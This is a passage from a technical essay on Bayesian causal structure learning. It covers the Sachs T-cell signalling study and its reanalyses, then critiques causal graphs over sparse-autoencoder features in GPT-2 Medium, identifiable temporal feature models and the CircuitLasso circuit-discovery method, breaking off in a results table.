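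### How interventions enter the score

In samples where an experimenter sets a variable, its value no longer depends on its parents, so the score leaves those samples out of that variable's term. It keeps them in all the other terms, because the other variables still respond to the manipulated one. With BDeu, this changes only the counts, which for each variable include just the samples in which nobody manipulated it.

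This can distinguish graphs that observation cannot. Suppose the true graph in the earlier three-variable example is X→Y→Z, and a researcher adds 100 inputs, setting Y to random values with variance one. On these inputs, X and Y are uncorrelated, but the correlation between Y and Z is still 0.6.

- In the chain X→Y→Z, the term for Y uses only the original 100 inputs, where X predicts Y as well as before.
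- In the fork X←Y→Z, the term for X uses all 200 inputs. Y is useless for predicting X on half of them, and the residual variance of X rises from 0.64 to 0.91.

The chain's likelihood is now about 400,000 times the fork's, and it exceeds that of X←Y←Z by a much larger factor. Support for X→Y rises from 0.36 to almost 1. If the researcher had pooled all 200 inputs and kept every term, the three graphs would have tied again, and the evidence for any connection between X and Y would have been weaker than with the first 100 inputs alone.

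The cell data show the same contrast. When Sachs et al. used 1,200 cells without specific interventions, they found ten connections and could not direct any of them. The bnlearn tutorial gets a similar result from 500 resampled data sets. Ten connections each appear in at least 94 percent of the graphs, but the more frequent direction occurs only 51 to 56 percent of the time. With the interventional data and the modified score, the tutorial recovers all 17 published arcs in the right direction. It also finds eight more, which Sachs et al. had found but discarded for their low frequency. The length of the published list therefore depends partly on the 85 percent threshold.

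### The experiment on Erk and Akt

None of the chemicals in the original data acted directly on Erk. The graph nevertheless contained the arc Erk→Akt, which implies that suppressing Erk should change Akt. Erk and PKA were also correlated, but the arc between them ran from PKA to Erk, so suppressing Erk should not change PKA.

Sachs et al. tested both predictions with small interfering RNA, short RNA molecules that reduce the production of a chosen protein. Suppressing Erk1, one of two closely related forms of Erk, lowered Akt phosphorylation (P < 0.0001) but had no detectable effect on PKA (P = 0.28).

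This is good evidence that the arc runs from Erk to Akt, because suppressing Erk1 would not have affected Akt if the true arc were Akt→Erk and there were no feedback. It is weaker evidence that the arc is direct, because, as the researchers acknowledge, an unmeasured molecule between Erk and Akt would produce the same result. Suppressing Erk2, the other form, did not affect Akt. The antibody had detected both forms together, so the single variable "Erk" combined two proteins that differ in their effect on Akt.

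The experiment also tested only one of the 17 arcs. A successful test of Erk→Akt is little evidence of whether 85 percent was a sensible threshold for the rest. Checking the threshold would require testing many arcs, including some with low frequencies, and comparing the success rates.

### Exact supports and uncertain targets

Eleven variables are few enough to calculate the posterior probability of every arc exactly. Eaton and Murphy did this in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions* (2007), using the dynamic programming method described in the previous section. The calculation took 30 seconds on a laptop.

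Eaton and Murphy first assumed, like Sachs et al., that each chemical acted only on its intended target. Their graph, which included every arc with posterior support above 0.5, agreed substantially with that of Sachs et al. but had several additional arcs. They suggest that Sachs et al.'s 500 high-scoring graphs may have been too few to reveal every supported arc. They add that the two analyses used different priors over graphs, so the search may not be the only cause of the difference.

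In a second analysis, they dropped the assumption about targets. They added six interventions to the graph as separate variables, with arcs allowed from interventions to molecules but not back. The posterior then covers the targets as well as the network. If a chemical has an arc to a molecule, that molecule gets separate parameters for the samples with and without the chemical.

The method recovered the known target of every chemical except G06976, whose effect on PKC it missed. It also found several targets for each chemical, typically the intended molecule and some of its neighbours. Psitectorigenin, for example, is meant to inhibit PIP2 but also had an arc to Plcγ. Eaton and Murphy consider this biologically plausible, since a chemical can act on an unmeasured molecule that affects several measured ones. Their longer draft, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*,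 reports that models with learned targets fit these data better than models with the assumed ones.

The second graph warrants caution. Eaton and Murphy allowed each variable at most two parents to save time. Mek has three in the network that Sachs et al. published, so this limit ruled out that network. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) compares several analyses of the cell data and finds fairly similar results among methods that assume the targets, and less similar results among methods that learn them. The data may not contain enough information to learn both the graph and the targets. The paper also constructs an example in which two variables have a hidden common cause and Eaton and Murphy's method gives its best scores to wrong graphs.

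### Problems with the data and the reference network

In *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data*, Mooij and Heskes (2013) found that the first 848 raw measurements of Raf and Mek under the Akt inhibitor were identical to those under another chemical, LY294002. They reported the error to the original researchers and otherwise left the data unchanged.

Their main objection concerns the interventions. Most of the chemicals change a molecule's activity, meaning how strongly it affects other molecules, rather than its abundance, which the cytometer measures. According to Mooij and Heskes, Sachs et al. dealt with this by replacing a molecule's measurements with "low" wherever a chemical inhibited it and "high" wherever a chemical activated it. This discards data and treats the intervention as more precise than it was.

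The direction of the arc between Raf and Mek can depend on such choices. Biologists agree that Raf activates Mek, and Sachs et al. found the arc Raf→Mek. But the Mek inhibitor strongly changes the measured level of Raf, which should not happen if Raf is only upstream of Mek. Mooij and Heskes modelled the chemicals as changes in activity and got Mek→Raf in their best acyclic graph. They attribute the change in Raf to feedback from Mek, and mention Eaton and Murphy's alternative explanation that the inhibitor also acts on other molecules. A DAG cannot contain arcs in both directions, so a posterior over DAGs may give high support to one direction when both are real.

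Mek and Erk pose the opposite problem. Mek is supposed to activate Erk, yet their scatter plot shows no dependence. If the textbook arc is correct, the data violate faithfulness.

Mooij and Heskes also scored the competing networks under their own model. In the simplest version, the log evidence was −96,500 for the textbook network, −92,000 for the network of Sachs et al. and −83,700 for their own acyclic graph. Their graph was bound to do best because they had searched for the highest score, but its lead of 8,300 log units over the next best network means that a sampler using this score would practically never visit the other two. When they allowed cycles, they found evidence of mutual influence in three pairs of molecules, including Akt and Erk. The experiment on Erk1 is also compatible with mutual influence, since it tested only one direction.

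Despite these doubts, researchers still use several versions of the network as ground truth for testing new algorithms. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses 20 arcs and lists the controversies. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) drops the arc from PIP3 to Plcγ to remove a cycle. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether Plcγ, PIP2 and PIP3 have arcs to the other molecules. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) advises against automatically treating the network as ground truth.

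Other papers treat a 17-arc graph as the truth. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) explains its strongest result on these data partly by the arc PKC→PKA, one of the two that Sachs et al. themselves described as not well established. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) runs 12 algorithms on 7,466 cells and counts the arcs that must be added, deleted or reversed to turn each result into the 17-arc graph. The best algorithm needs 12 changes. A graph with no arcs would need 17, and four of the algorithms do worse than that. It is hard to tell how much of this error comes from the algorithms and how much from the data or the 17-arc graph itself.

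### Choosing the next experiment

A posterior over graphs can also help researchers decide what to manipulate next. Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, compare the problem to the game of Twenty Questions, where a good question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. They draw a sample of graphs from the current posterior. For each possible intervention, they group the graphs by what the intervention would reveal, for example which variables lie downstream of the manipulated one. They then calculate the entropy

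H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of graphs in each group, and choose the intervention with the highest H. With enough new samples, H is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the graph, so there is no need to simulate future data.

Suppose only the three tied graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y→Z and X←Y←Z remain, each with probability one third. Manipulating X would affect other variables only in the first graph, so the groups have shares of one third and two thirds, and H is 0.92 bits. Manipulating Y would affect Z alone in the first graph, both X and Z in the second, and X alone in the third. The outcome is different for each graph, so H is 1.58 bits and Y is the better choice. Zemplenyi and Miller also tested a simpler criterion that needs only the arc supports.

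In simulations with ten variables, this strategy needed far fewer interventions than random choice to get equally close to the true graph, but it did not work well on the cell data. Zemplenyi and Miller started with the 1,800 cells without targeted interventions, then added the data from interventions on five molecules, one molecule at a time. After each step they compared the median probability graph with a benchmark version of the network. The first interventions moved the graph further from the benchmark. They then tried all 120 possible sequences, and even the best one moved the graph away from the benchmark at first.

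To find out why, they simulated data from the benchmark network itself, so all the assumptions held. By the fourth experiment, the inferred graph was on average within one arc of the truth. This suggests that the algorithm works and that the cells violate its assumptions. Zemplenyi and Miller point to cycles and to chemicals that change activity. They also note that the cell data covered interventions on only five of the 11 molecules. The benchmark may also be wrong, so some apparent errors might not be errors.

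### Cells and activations compared

Language models avoid several of these difficulties. With activation patching, a researcher knows exactly which number changed and its new value, so there is no need to infer the target or ask whether the intervention changed activity or abundance. The model's wiring is also known, and within a single pass, later layers cannot affect earlier ones. Acyclicity therefore holds by design for activations from different layers, whereas signalling pathways probably violate it.

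In other respects the cell study had the easier problem. Its 11 variables allow 110 possible arcs, while the 64 features that Meherab and colleagues used allow 4,032. Biologists had chosen the 11 molecules, and the chemicals to manipulate them, based on about two decades of research, which also supplied a network to compare the result with. SAE features usually have no such reference. The model's wiring shows which influences are possible, but not which ones matter for a given behaviour.

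Sachs et al. could reasonably treat their 5,400 cells as independent observations because each cell is a separate unit. Activations from neighbouring words of one text, however, depend on much of the same context, so a score that treats them as independent will exaggerate the evidence. In the extreme case, entering every row twice squares the likelihood ratio between any two graphs without adding information. SAE features are also sparse, which makes them even more skewed than the protein concentrations, for which the linear Gaussian analysis failed.

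Testing an arc is much easier in a language model. Sachs et al. needed a new laboratory experiment to test one arc, whereas a researcher with access to a model could patch the source of each of the 17 arcs in a graph of this size. With thousands of features, testing every arc takes a lot of compute, and a posterior could help researchers decide which interventions to run first. But Zemplenyi and Miller's method is limited to networks with fewer than 25 variables.

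## Causal Concept Graphs in GPT-2 Medium

In March 2026, Meherab and colleagues fitted causal graphs to activations from GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, to find out which features interact during multi-step reasoning and in what order. They had much less information to work from than the T-cell researchers. They produced three Causal Concept Graphs, one per data set, each with 64 SAE features as its variables. Together the graphs contain 720 arcs, none with a measure of confidence. A posterior could supply one, but the arcs also have problems that a probability would not reveal.

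### From 300 prompts to a graph

The prompts came from ARC-Challenge (school science questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps) and LogiQA (logic puzzles), with 300 examples from each. For every prompt, the researchers recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 24. The residual stream holds a list of 1,024 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer reads and adds to this list. The researchers then averaged the lists over all the tokens in the prompt (mean-pooling).

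They then trained a separate SAE with 256 features on these averages for each data set. The SAE calculates a strength for every feature, keeps the 13 largest and sets the rest to zero (TopK). It has about 525,000 adjustable weights, but the 300 averaged lists contain only about 307,000 numbers, so some of its features may describe these particular prompts rather than anything general about GPT-2. The researchers also evaluated the graphs on the same examples.

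A histogram in the paper shows that the LogiQA prompts have close to zero words, which Meherab and colleagues attribute to the data set's separate context fields. They don't say whether they added the context before running the model. If they didn't, the LogiQA graph describes activations on nearly empty prompts, and its chain-like shape can't reflect step-by-step deduction, which is the explanation they suggest.

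For each data set, they put the 64 most frequently active features into a table C with 300 rows and 64 columns. They then searched for a matrix W that predicts each column from the others, so that C ≈ CW. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature i in the prediction of feature j, and a weight that differs from zero counts as an arc i→j. The search minimises

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02 Σ|Wᵢⱼ| + 0.05 h(W), where h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64

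The squared errors penalise poor predictions, the sum of absolute weights pushes small weights to zero, and h(W) penalises loops. W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. The trace of its exponential adds up the products of squared weights along every route that returns to its starting point, so h(W) is zero only if there are no loops. This loop penalty comes from NOTEARS, a 2018 method that turned the search for a DAG into a smooth optimisation problem. The researchers call their method DAGMA-style, but DAGMA, a later method, uses a different loop penalty.

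The search ended with h(W) at about 0.0005 for each graph, which the researchers treat as zero. Two opposite arcs between the same two features, each with weight w, add about w⁴ to h(W), so a graph with a value of 0.0005 could include a loop with weights of 0.15. The evaluation would count both arcs in that loop, because it counts any weight above 0.01. The published graphs may be acyclic, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

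The number of arcs also depends on the penalty on the weights. With the chosen penalty of 0.02, the graphs have 226, 260 and 234 arcs. With a penalty of 0.1, fewer than 50 arcs remain.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

The main evidence for the graphs is the Causal Fidelity Score. It measures how much the "ablation" of features with many outgoing arcs changes downstream features, compared with the "ablation" of randomly chosen features. A score of 1 is supposed to mean no better than chance.

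| Data set | Arcs | Features ranked by graph | Ranked by variance | Ranked by magnitude | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Average | | 5.65 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 1.03 |

The paper calls the variance ranking "ROME-style". ROME locates stored facts by running a model on corrupted inputs, but Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their version only ranks features by variance.

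In an ordinary ablation, researchers set an activation to zero inside the network, run the remaining layers and observe what changes. Here the effect of ablating feature i is

Δᵢ = average over the children j of ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0, minus [CW]ⱼ‖₁

where cᵢ is the column of feature i and [CW]ⱼ is the fitted prediction for feature j. That prediction is a weighted sum of columns, so setting cᵢ to zero changes it by exactly cᵢWᵢⱼ. The formula therefore reduces to

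Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i over all examples) × (average weight of its outgoing arcs)

This calculation ablates features only in the fitted matrix W, not in GPT-2 itself, and the same matrix determines which features count as having many outgoing arcs. A high score therefore shows that the highly connected features have large weights in W, but not that they influence anything in the network. Total activation is also a factor in Δᵢ, so strongly active features score well whatever their role, which explains why the rankings by variance and magnitude do better than chance.

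The score also has a problem with features that have no outgoing arcs, for which Δ is zero. To get the score, the researchers divide Δ for each of 20 highly connected features by Δ for a random feature, replacing any denominator below 0.001 with 0.001 and any ratio above 10 with 10. A random feature without outgoing arcs therefore almost always produces a ratio of 10. If half of the random features have no outgoing arcs, the other half need an average ratio of only 1.3 to give the reported 5.65. The appendix states that most randomly drawn features have no outgoing arcs, so the average for the rest would be even lower.

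Meherab and colleagues argue that the limits make their score a conservative lower bound. Removing the cap would raise the score, but it would then mostly reflect how many features have no outgoing arcs and would be a poor measure of how influential the others are. They suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arcs, which would be a better comparison.

The random baseline is also hard to explain. If half the features had no outgoing arcs, a quarter of random pairs would match a feature that has them with one that doesn't. These pairs alone would bring the baseline to about 2.5. The reported figure is 1.032 ± 0.034 for all three data sets, even though their graphs differ. The researchers describe it as near 1 "by construction", so they may have calculated it differently.

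The paper's abstract calls the graphs "stable across seeds". The analysis used five random seeds, but the paper reports only the spread of the score, 0.63 around an average of 5.65. It gives one arc count per data set and doesn't report how many arcs any two runs shared. Two graphs could have similar scores without sharing any arcs, because the score depends on the number and weight of outgoing arcs, not on where they lead. Two random graphs with 226 arcs each would share about 13 of the 4,032 possible arcs, so a useful stability check would compare the actual overlap with 13. If the seeds also changed the SAE, one would first have to match features across runs. All five seeds used the same prompts, so even a large overlap wouldn't show that the arcs would reappear with 300 new prompts.

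### Twelve shared examples per pair

The data are thin for graphs of this size. With 13 active features in each of 300 examples, there are 3,900 activations. If all of them fall on the 64 chosen features, each feature is active in about 61 examples on average. The 13 active features in each example form 78 pairs, which gives 23,400 joint activations across 2,016 possible pairs, or an average of 11.6 examples per pair. Dependence between features can raise the count for some pairs only by lowering it for others. Any activations that fall on the other 192 features reduce these averages.

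These dozen examples have to be used both to choose among 4,032 possible arcs and to determine whether two features are connected directly or only through a third. Three independent features would be active together in only two or three examples. Activation strengths add some information, but for most pairs, at least one of the two strengths is zero in most examples.

The linear model could even find arcs between independent features. The published formula has no intercept (constant term), and the researchers don't mention subtracting each column's average first. Without that step, any two features that are never negative appear related. Suppose two independent features each take the value 1 in a fifth of the examples and 0 in the rest. Without an intercept, the best prediction of one from the other has a weight of 0.2, which is 20 times the threshold for an outgoing arc. With 63 possible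 predictors, the weight would spread over several features, but those weights would still have to compensate for the missing constant.

### Thirteen places for 256 features

TopK itself creates dependence because exactly 13 features are active at a time, so one can turn on only if another turns off. When all activity falls on 64 equally frequent features, the average correlation between the on/off states of two features is −1/63, or −0.016, which is too small to detect in 300 examples. The features are still jointly dependent, because the states of any 63 determine the last.

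Competition has larger effects when features activate in groups. Suppose that a common question format activates the same eight features in half of the prompts. The other 56 features then share five places in those prompts, where each is active 9 percent of the time, and 13 places in the rest, where each is active 23 percent of the time. Each of the 56 therefore has a correlation of about −0.19 with each of the eight, which produces 448 correlated pairs even if nothing in GPT-2 connects the two groups.

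Strengthening one feature can push another off the list, which could be called a causal effect within the SAE. But the SAE isn't part of GPT-2 and is used only to measure its activations. A DAG also couldn't represent this effect correctly, because either feature can displace the other.

Meherab and colleagues also trained the SAE with a penalty on the covariances between features, to make the features more distinct. The penalty shrinks the covariances that a linear model needs to infer the graph. If it had removed them completely, the best linear graph of centred data would have been empty. The arcs describe the dependence that remained, so a different penalty strength could produce a different graph from the same GPT-2 activations. The researchers tried to measure the penalty's effect, but features that never varied produced undefined correlations, and they treat the comparison as qualitative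 only.

### Arcs between features of one layer

Features read from the same layer and token position can't cause one another in the network. The SAE computes them all from the same 1,024 numbers, which GPT-2 computes from the output of layer 11 at that token and earlier ones. Changing one feature at layer 12 affects layer 13 onwards, but not the other features at layer 12.

Mean-pooling doesn't create a path between them. The layer-12 activation at the third token can affect the ninth token only in later layers, not in layer 12. There would be a path if the model were generating text, because an activation can affect the next word, which the model then reads as input. A fixed prompt has no such path because its words don't depend on the activations.

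Averaging also discards the order in which features appear, although order was part of the original question. A feature that is strong at one token and absent elsewhere can look the same as one that is weak throughout. Because the researchers averaged before applying the SAE, a feature in the table may not be among the 13 strongest at any single token.

An arc between two such features still indicates that one helps a linear model predict the other across prompts. This may be because both respond to the same word or topic, or to the same computation in an earlier layer. Their SAE directions may also overlap, with near-duplicate features as the extreme case, or the features may compete under TopK. Such an arc could help a researcher find groups of features that tend to occur in the same sort of question, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of them.

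Neither a longer MC^3 run nor more prompts would help with this. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.2 only because both respond to the topic of the prompt, which isn't in the table. With 300 prompts, the BIC approximation gives each direction of the arc 26 times the weight of no arc. If the three possible graphs have equal prior probability, adjacency support is 0.98. With 3,000 prompts it is practically 1. This high support is correct evidence that the features are dependent, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that one influences the other.

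Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) avoided the problem by using several layers. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, they trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of image-classification networks. They averaged each feature over the image, as Meherab and colleagues did over the prompt, and then sorted the values into two bins. But they also intervened in the network by setting each feature to zero at random with probability 0.1, running the remaining layers and recording the effects. Their Bayesian network allowed arcs only from one autoencoded layer to the next, so every arc pointed in a possible direction of influence.

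Harradon and colleagues connected every feature to all features of the next layer and estimated the conditional probabilities, but left inferring which arcs exist for future work. In a network trained on pictures of pedestrians, a feature that seemed to detect a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output probability, and one that seemed to detect feet had an effect of 0.0007. MC^3 could have estimated arc supports for this design, using the T-cell study's score for interventions.

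### Direction taken from variance

If the 64 features could influence one another, the direction of an arc might still depend on nothing more than the scale of the measurements. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, demonstrated this for methods that minimise squared errors, including NOTEARS. With two variables that have correlation ρ, the errors for the two directions are

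error(X→Y) = Var(X) + (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)

error(Y→X) = Var(Y) + (1 − ρ²)Var(X)

The variable without a parent contributes its full variance to the error, and the other contributes only the variance left after regression on its parent. The error of X→Y minus the error of Y→X is ρ²(Var(X) − Var(Y)), so the method always picks the arc from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. If X has variance 1, Y has variance 4 and their correlation is 0.5, X→Y has an error of 4 and Y→X has an error of 4.75. Multiplying X by four raises its variance to 16 and changes the errors to 19 and 16, which reverses the arc.

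The variance of a sparse feature depends largely on how often it is active. A 0/1 feature that is active in 5 percent of examples has a variance of about 0.05, and one active in 20 percent has a variance of 0.16. At equal strength, the arc between them would tend to run from the rarer feature to the more common one. Meherab and colleagues don't mention rescaling the columns, so this effect may have determined the direction of some of their 720 arcs. Giving every column the same variance would remove the preference, but with only two variables the two directions would then tie.

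In the simulations commonly used to test such methods, variance is a good guide to direction. Each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its parents, so variance tends to grow along the arcs. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated graphs. NOTEARS did very well on these data, but far worse once the researchers gave every variable the same variance. On the original data, a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the ones before it performed about as well as NOTEARS.

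NOTEARS starts from an empty graph. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that its early steps matter so much because, after the first step, the gradients tend to be larger for arcs into variables with large remaining errors, usually those with high variance, and the loop penalty then suppresses the opposite arcs. On the T-cell data, varsortability was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and the methods had no consistent advantage.

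Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute the explanation. They construct a three-variable example in which variance increases along every arc, yet a wrong graph has a lower squared error (1.92) than the true one (2.00). They argue instead that squared error is reliable only when all variables have noise of roughly equal variance. Standardising the data destroys this equality. In simulated graphs with 50 variables, it made the largest noise variance about 2,000 times the smallest. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) treats both low varsortability and unequal noise as possible reasons for the failures.

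Both explanations imply that a change of scale can change the graph, so the dispute makes little difference to how an arc should be interpreted. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In one test in *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026), standardisation raised the number of wrong arcs from 12.8 to 18.8 for one version of a new optimiser and from 14.9 to 19.5 for another, while the greedy search GES stayed at 14.9. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* reports that optimisers of this kind coped well with most of the violated assumptions it tested, but not with changes of scale.

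In *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy. Three of the four authors had developed DAGMA. Their method replaces squared error with a likelihood that gives each variable its own noise variance, and adds a penalty that favours sparse graphs. For Gaussian data, the best graphs no longer depend on scale. But under faithfulness, the method identifies only the Markov equivalence class, so removing the dependence on scale also removes the apparent knowledge of direction. An MC^3 analysis with BGe, which also scores equivalent graphs equally, would show many of these directions as undecided.

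### Concept graphs with an identifiability proof

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, take a more optimistic view of graphs over features. They learn the features and the arcs together, and they keep the order of the tokens. Their model is

xₜ = Azₜ

zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + Mzₜ + εₜ

where xₜ is the activation at token t, zₜ contains the features, and εₜ is noise. The matrices B_τ describe how features depend on features τ tokens earlier, and M describes dependences within a token. They prove that the model is identifiable under certain assumptions. This means that two versions of it can produce the same distribution of activations only if they differ in the order and scale of the features. The arcs are then unique as well, including their directions.

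The proof requires that

- the distribution of the features is smooth and gives every combination of values a positive density;
- earlier features change the distribution of later ones in sufficiently varied ways;
- the dependences are sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour that is also connected to all its other neighbours;
- two features with a connection within a token don't have the same parents at earlier tokens.

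The model also assumes linear effects and no loops within a token. The fitting procedure assumes Laplace noise rather than Gaussian noise, because Gaussian noise would leave some versions of the features indistinguishable.

These are substantial advantages over a graph of averaged activations. The order of tokens can determine the direction of an arc between them, and information from earlier tokens may help direct arcs within a token. In tests on simulated data with up to 1,024 variables, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier method with similar guarantees ran out of memory above 200 variables.

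Song and colleagues then trained their model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Their model links "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in legal texts, and nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. In a test with legal documents, the coefficient for the expected relation differed from the rest of its matrix by about 20 standard deviations, compared with only 0.5 for a regression on ordinary SAE features.

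However, the theorem may not apply to these activations, because its proof assumes a smooth and positive density and the researchers again used TopK, which sets most features to exactly zero. Some features also seem to have several meanings. In the published examples, feature 2592 stands for a location in one arc, "research" in another and the JavaScript word "module" in a third. The objection to same-layer arcs also still holds. All the activations come from one layer and from existing texts, so the activation at "appeals" didn't produce the one at "affirmed". The arc describes a regularity of legal writing to which Pythia's activations respond, which is interesting but doesn't show how information flows through the network.

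Even if an identifiability theorem applied perfectly, individual arcs would remain uncertain with finite data. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) defines identifiability as unique recovery "in the limit of infinite data". Suppose the true graph fits better than its nearest rival by an average log-likelihood of 0.001 per observation, and the two have equal prior probability. Any difference above zero is enough for identifiability, but with 300 independent observations the expected log-likelihood advantage is only 0.3, which corresponds to a support of 0.57 for the true graph. With 10,000 observations, the expected advantage is 10 and the support exceeds 0.9999.

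The model is fitted to 50 million tokens, but with 3,072 features and 20 time lags, its B matrices alone contain 189 million coefficients. Song and colleagues keep the largest coefficient over the 20 lags for each pair of features, which tends to pick out chance fluctuations as well as real effects. They list an arc from a month to a full date with a coefficient of 0.02 but give no interval. A posterior for that coefficient would show whether the data rule out zero.

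Chen and colleagues give a small example of how much identifiable methods can disagree on real activations. They generated news items, fairy tales and plain texts, each with a background, a condition and an ending, and recorded the last hidden states of six language models. They expected three arcs among these parts in each model, or 18 in total. On the same data, their own algorithm recovered 15 of the 18 and an older algorithm with a similar guarantee recovered eight. The two algorithms disagreed on seven arcs. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

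### A proposed MC^3 reanalysis

No published study appears to have run MC^3 on language-model activations, so this is a proposal with a rough forecast. The input would be the same table of 300 examples and 64 features, and Gibby can handle a network of this size. One could record each feature as on or off and use BDeu, then repeat the analysis with BGe on the activation strengths. Neither score fits the data well. BGe assumes Gaussian noise, which mostly-zero columns can't have, and BDeu is distorted when parent combinations are missing from the data, which would be common here.

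The main result would be an adjacency support for each of the 2,016 pairs. The table gives an idea of the values for two features, assuming each is active in 61 of the 300 examples. It uses the BIC approximation for on/off data and compares two priors. One treats the three possible graphs as equally likely, and the other is the sparse prior for 64 variables, with a factor of 1/64 per arc.

| Examples with both features active | Adjacency support, equal prior | Adjacency support, sparse prior |
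|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| 28 | practically 1 | 0.999 |

A pair with 20 joint activations would look well supported under one prior and almost certainly unconnected under the other. If all 2,016 pairs were independent, about 15 would reach 20 by chance, which is a good reason to prefer the sparse prior. In the full analysis, other features could explain some of the dependence between two features, so the supports would differ from those in the table. A published result would have to report the supports under both priors and several values of BDeu's α.

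The reanalysis would list the published arcs next to these supports. This would show how many of the 226 arcs for ARC-Challenge join pairs with a support above 0.5, and which other pairs have similar support but no arc in the published graph. The supports would have to agree between several runs from different starting graphs. The whole analysis should also be repeated with newly trained SAEs and new prompts, because a posterior for one table is conditional on that table's 64 columns.

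To measure the effect of competition, one could simulate 256 features with independent random strengths, adjusted so that each is active about as often as in the real data. One would then apply TopK, select the 64 most active features, and run the same sampler. Any well-supported pair in the simulated results would come from TopK or chance. If the simulation produced nearly as many of these pairs as the real data, there would be little reason to interpret the real ones.

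The results table should have no column for direction, because two features in the same layer of GPT-2 cannot directly influence each other. The sampler would still produce a support for each direction, and some would be high. The remaining column could be headed "support for a direct statistical dependence among these 64 features".

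## CircuitLasso and a known order of computation

Arcs between features of different layers have a natural direction because a transformer computes its layers one after another. In June 2026, Yin and colleagues built this order into CircuitLasso, a method that predicts each part of a language model from the parts that come earlier in the computation. This order rules out loops and fixes the direction of each arc. It would also make arc support a simple sum. However, missing variables and activations without noise can each still give a wrong arc high support.

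### Predicting each component from earlier ones

For model components, the researchers choose several places in the network, such as the outputs of attention heads (which move information between tokens) and of MLPs (which transform it at each token). They record a list of numbers at each place and average it over the tokens, so every prompt gives one row of data. They then predict each number xⱼ from all the numbers at earlier places:

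xⱼ ≈ Σ aᵢⱼxᵢ

The coefficients minimise the squared error plus the same kind of penalty on absolute weights as in Causal Concept Graphs. The known order of computation rules out loops, so the method needs no loop penalty and is the lasso, a standard regression method. Each nonzero coefficient counts as an arc.

In *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Shojaie and Michailidis (2009) had already shown that when p variables have a natural order, estimating their DAG reduces to p − 1 separate lasso regressions. They also showed that the ordinary lasso, which CircuitLasso uses, reliably finds the true arcs only under stringent conditions. The adaptive lasso, which relaxes the penalty on coefficients with large initial estimates, needs milder conditions.

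CircuitLasso's main attraction is that it needs little compute. Recording activations takes one run of the model per prompt, without patching or gradients. The compute needed for the regression grows roughly with the square of the number of places recorded, so the method saves the most when researchers record few places and use long prompts.

### Transformers with built-in circuits

Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits, so it is a poor test for methods that look for circuits. One well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the correct name out of two. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that some components outside this published circuit affect the output more than some components inside it. In *InterpBench*, they therefore built 86 small transformers whose circuits they chose in advance.

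Most of them start from a short program, such as one that counts how often a letter has occurred. The tool Tracr can compile such a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a new transformer to imitate the compiled one's internal computation. During training, they repeatedly replaced a component's activation with its value from another input. The output had to change as it would in the compiled model if the component belonged to the circuit, and stay the same otherwise. They continued until the 16 main models passed both tests on all validation examples.

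The circuits are known only approximately. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, which they hadn't done in training, some components outside the circuits affected the output. In one of the 16 models, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 percent of outputs. They point out that setting activations to zero is widely considered unreliable, but they accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct. The training also replaces whole components rather than connections, so it doesn't directly rule out an extra connection between two components of the circuit.

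### Results on 53 edges

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two faster approximations of patching on 17 tasks, which were the 16 main cases and a small transformer for a simplified IOI task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate, all at once, the effect of patching each connection. EAP-ig averages gradients from several points to improve the estimate. They measured error by the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that must be changed to get the true circuit.

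The last three columns of the table come from adding up the case-by-case results, which are averages over three trials.

| Method | Mean error, 17 tasks | Mean seconds per task | Mean error, 16 cases | True edges found, of 53 | False edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 2.35 | 23 | 7 |
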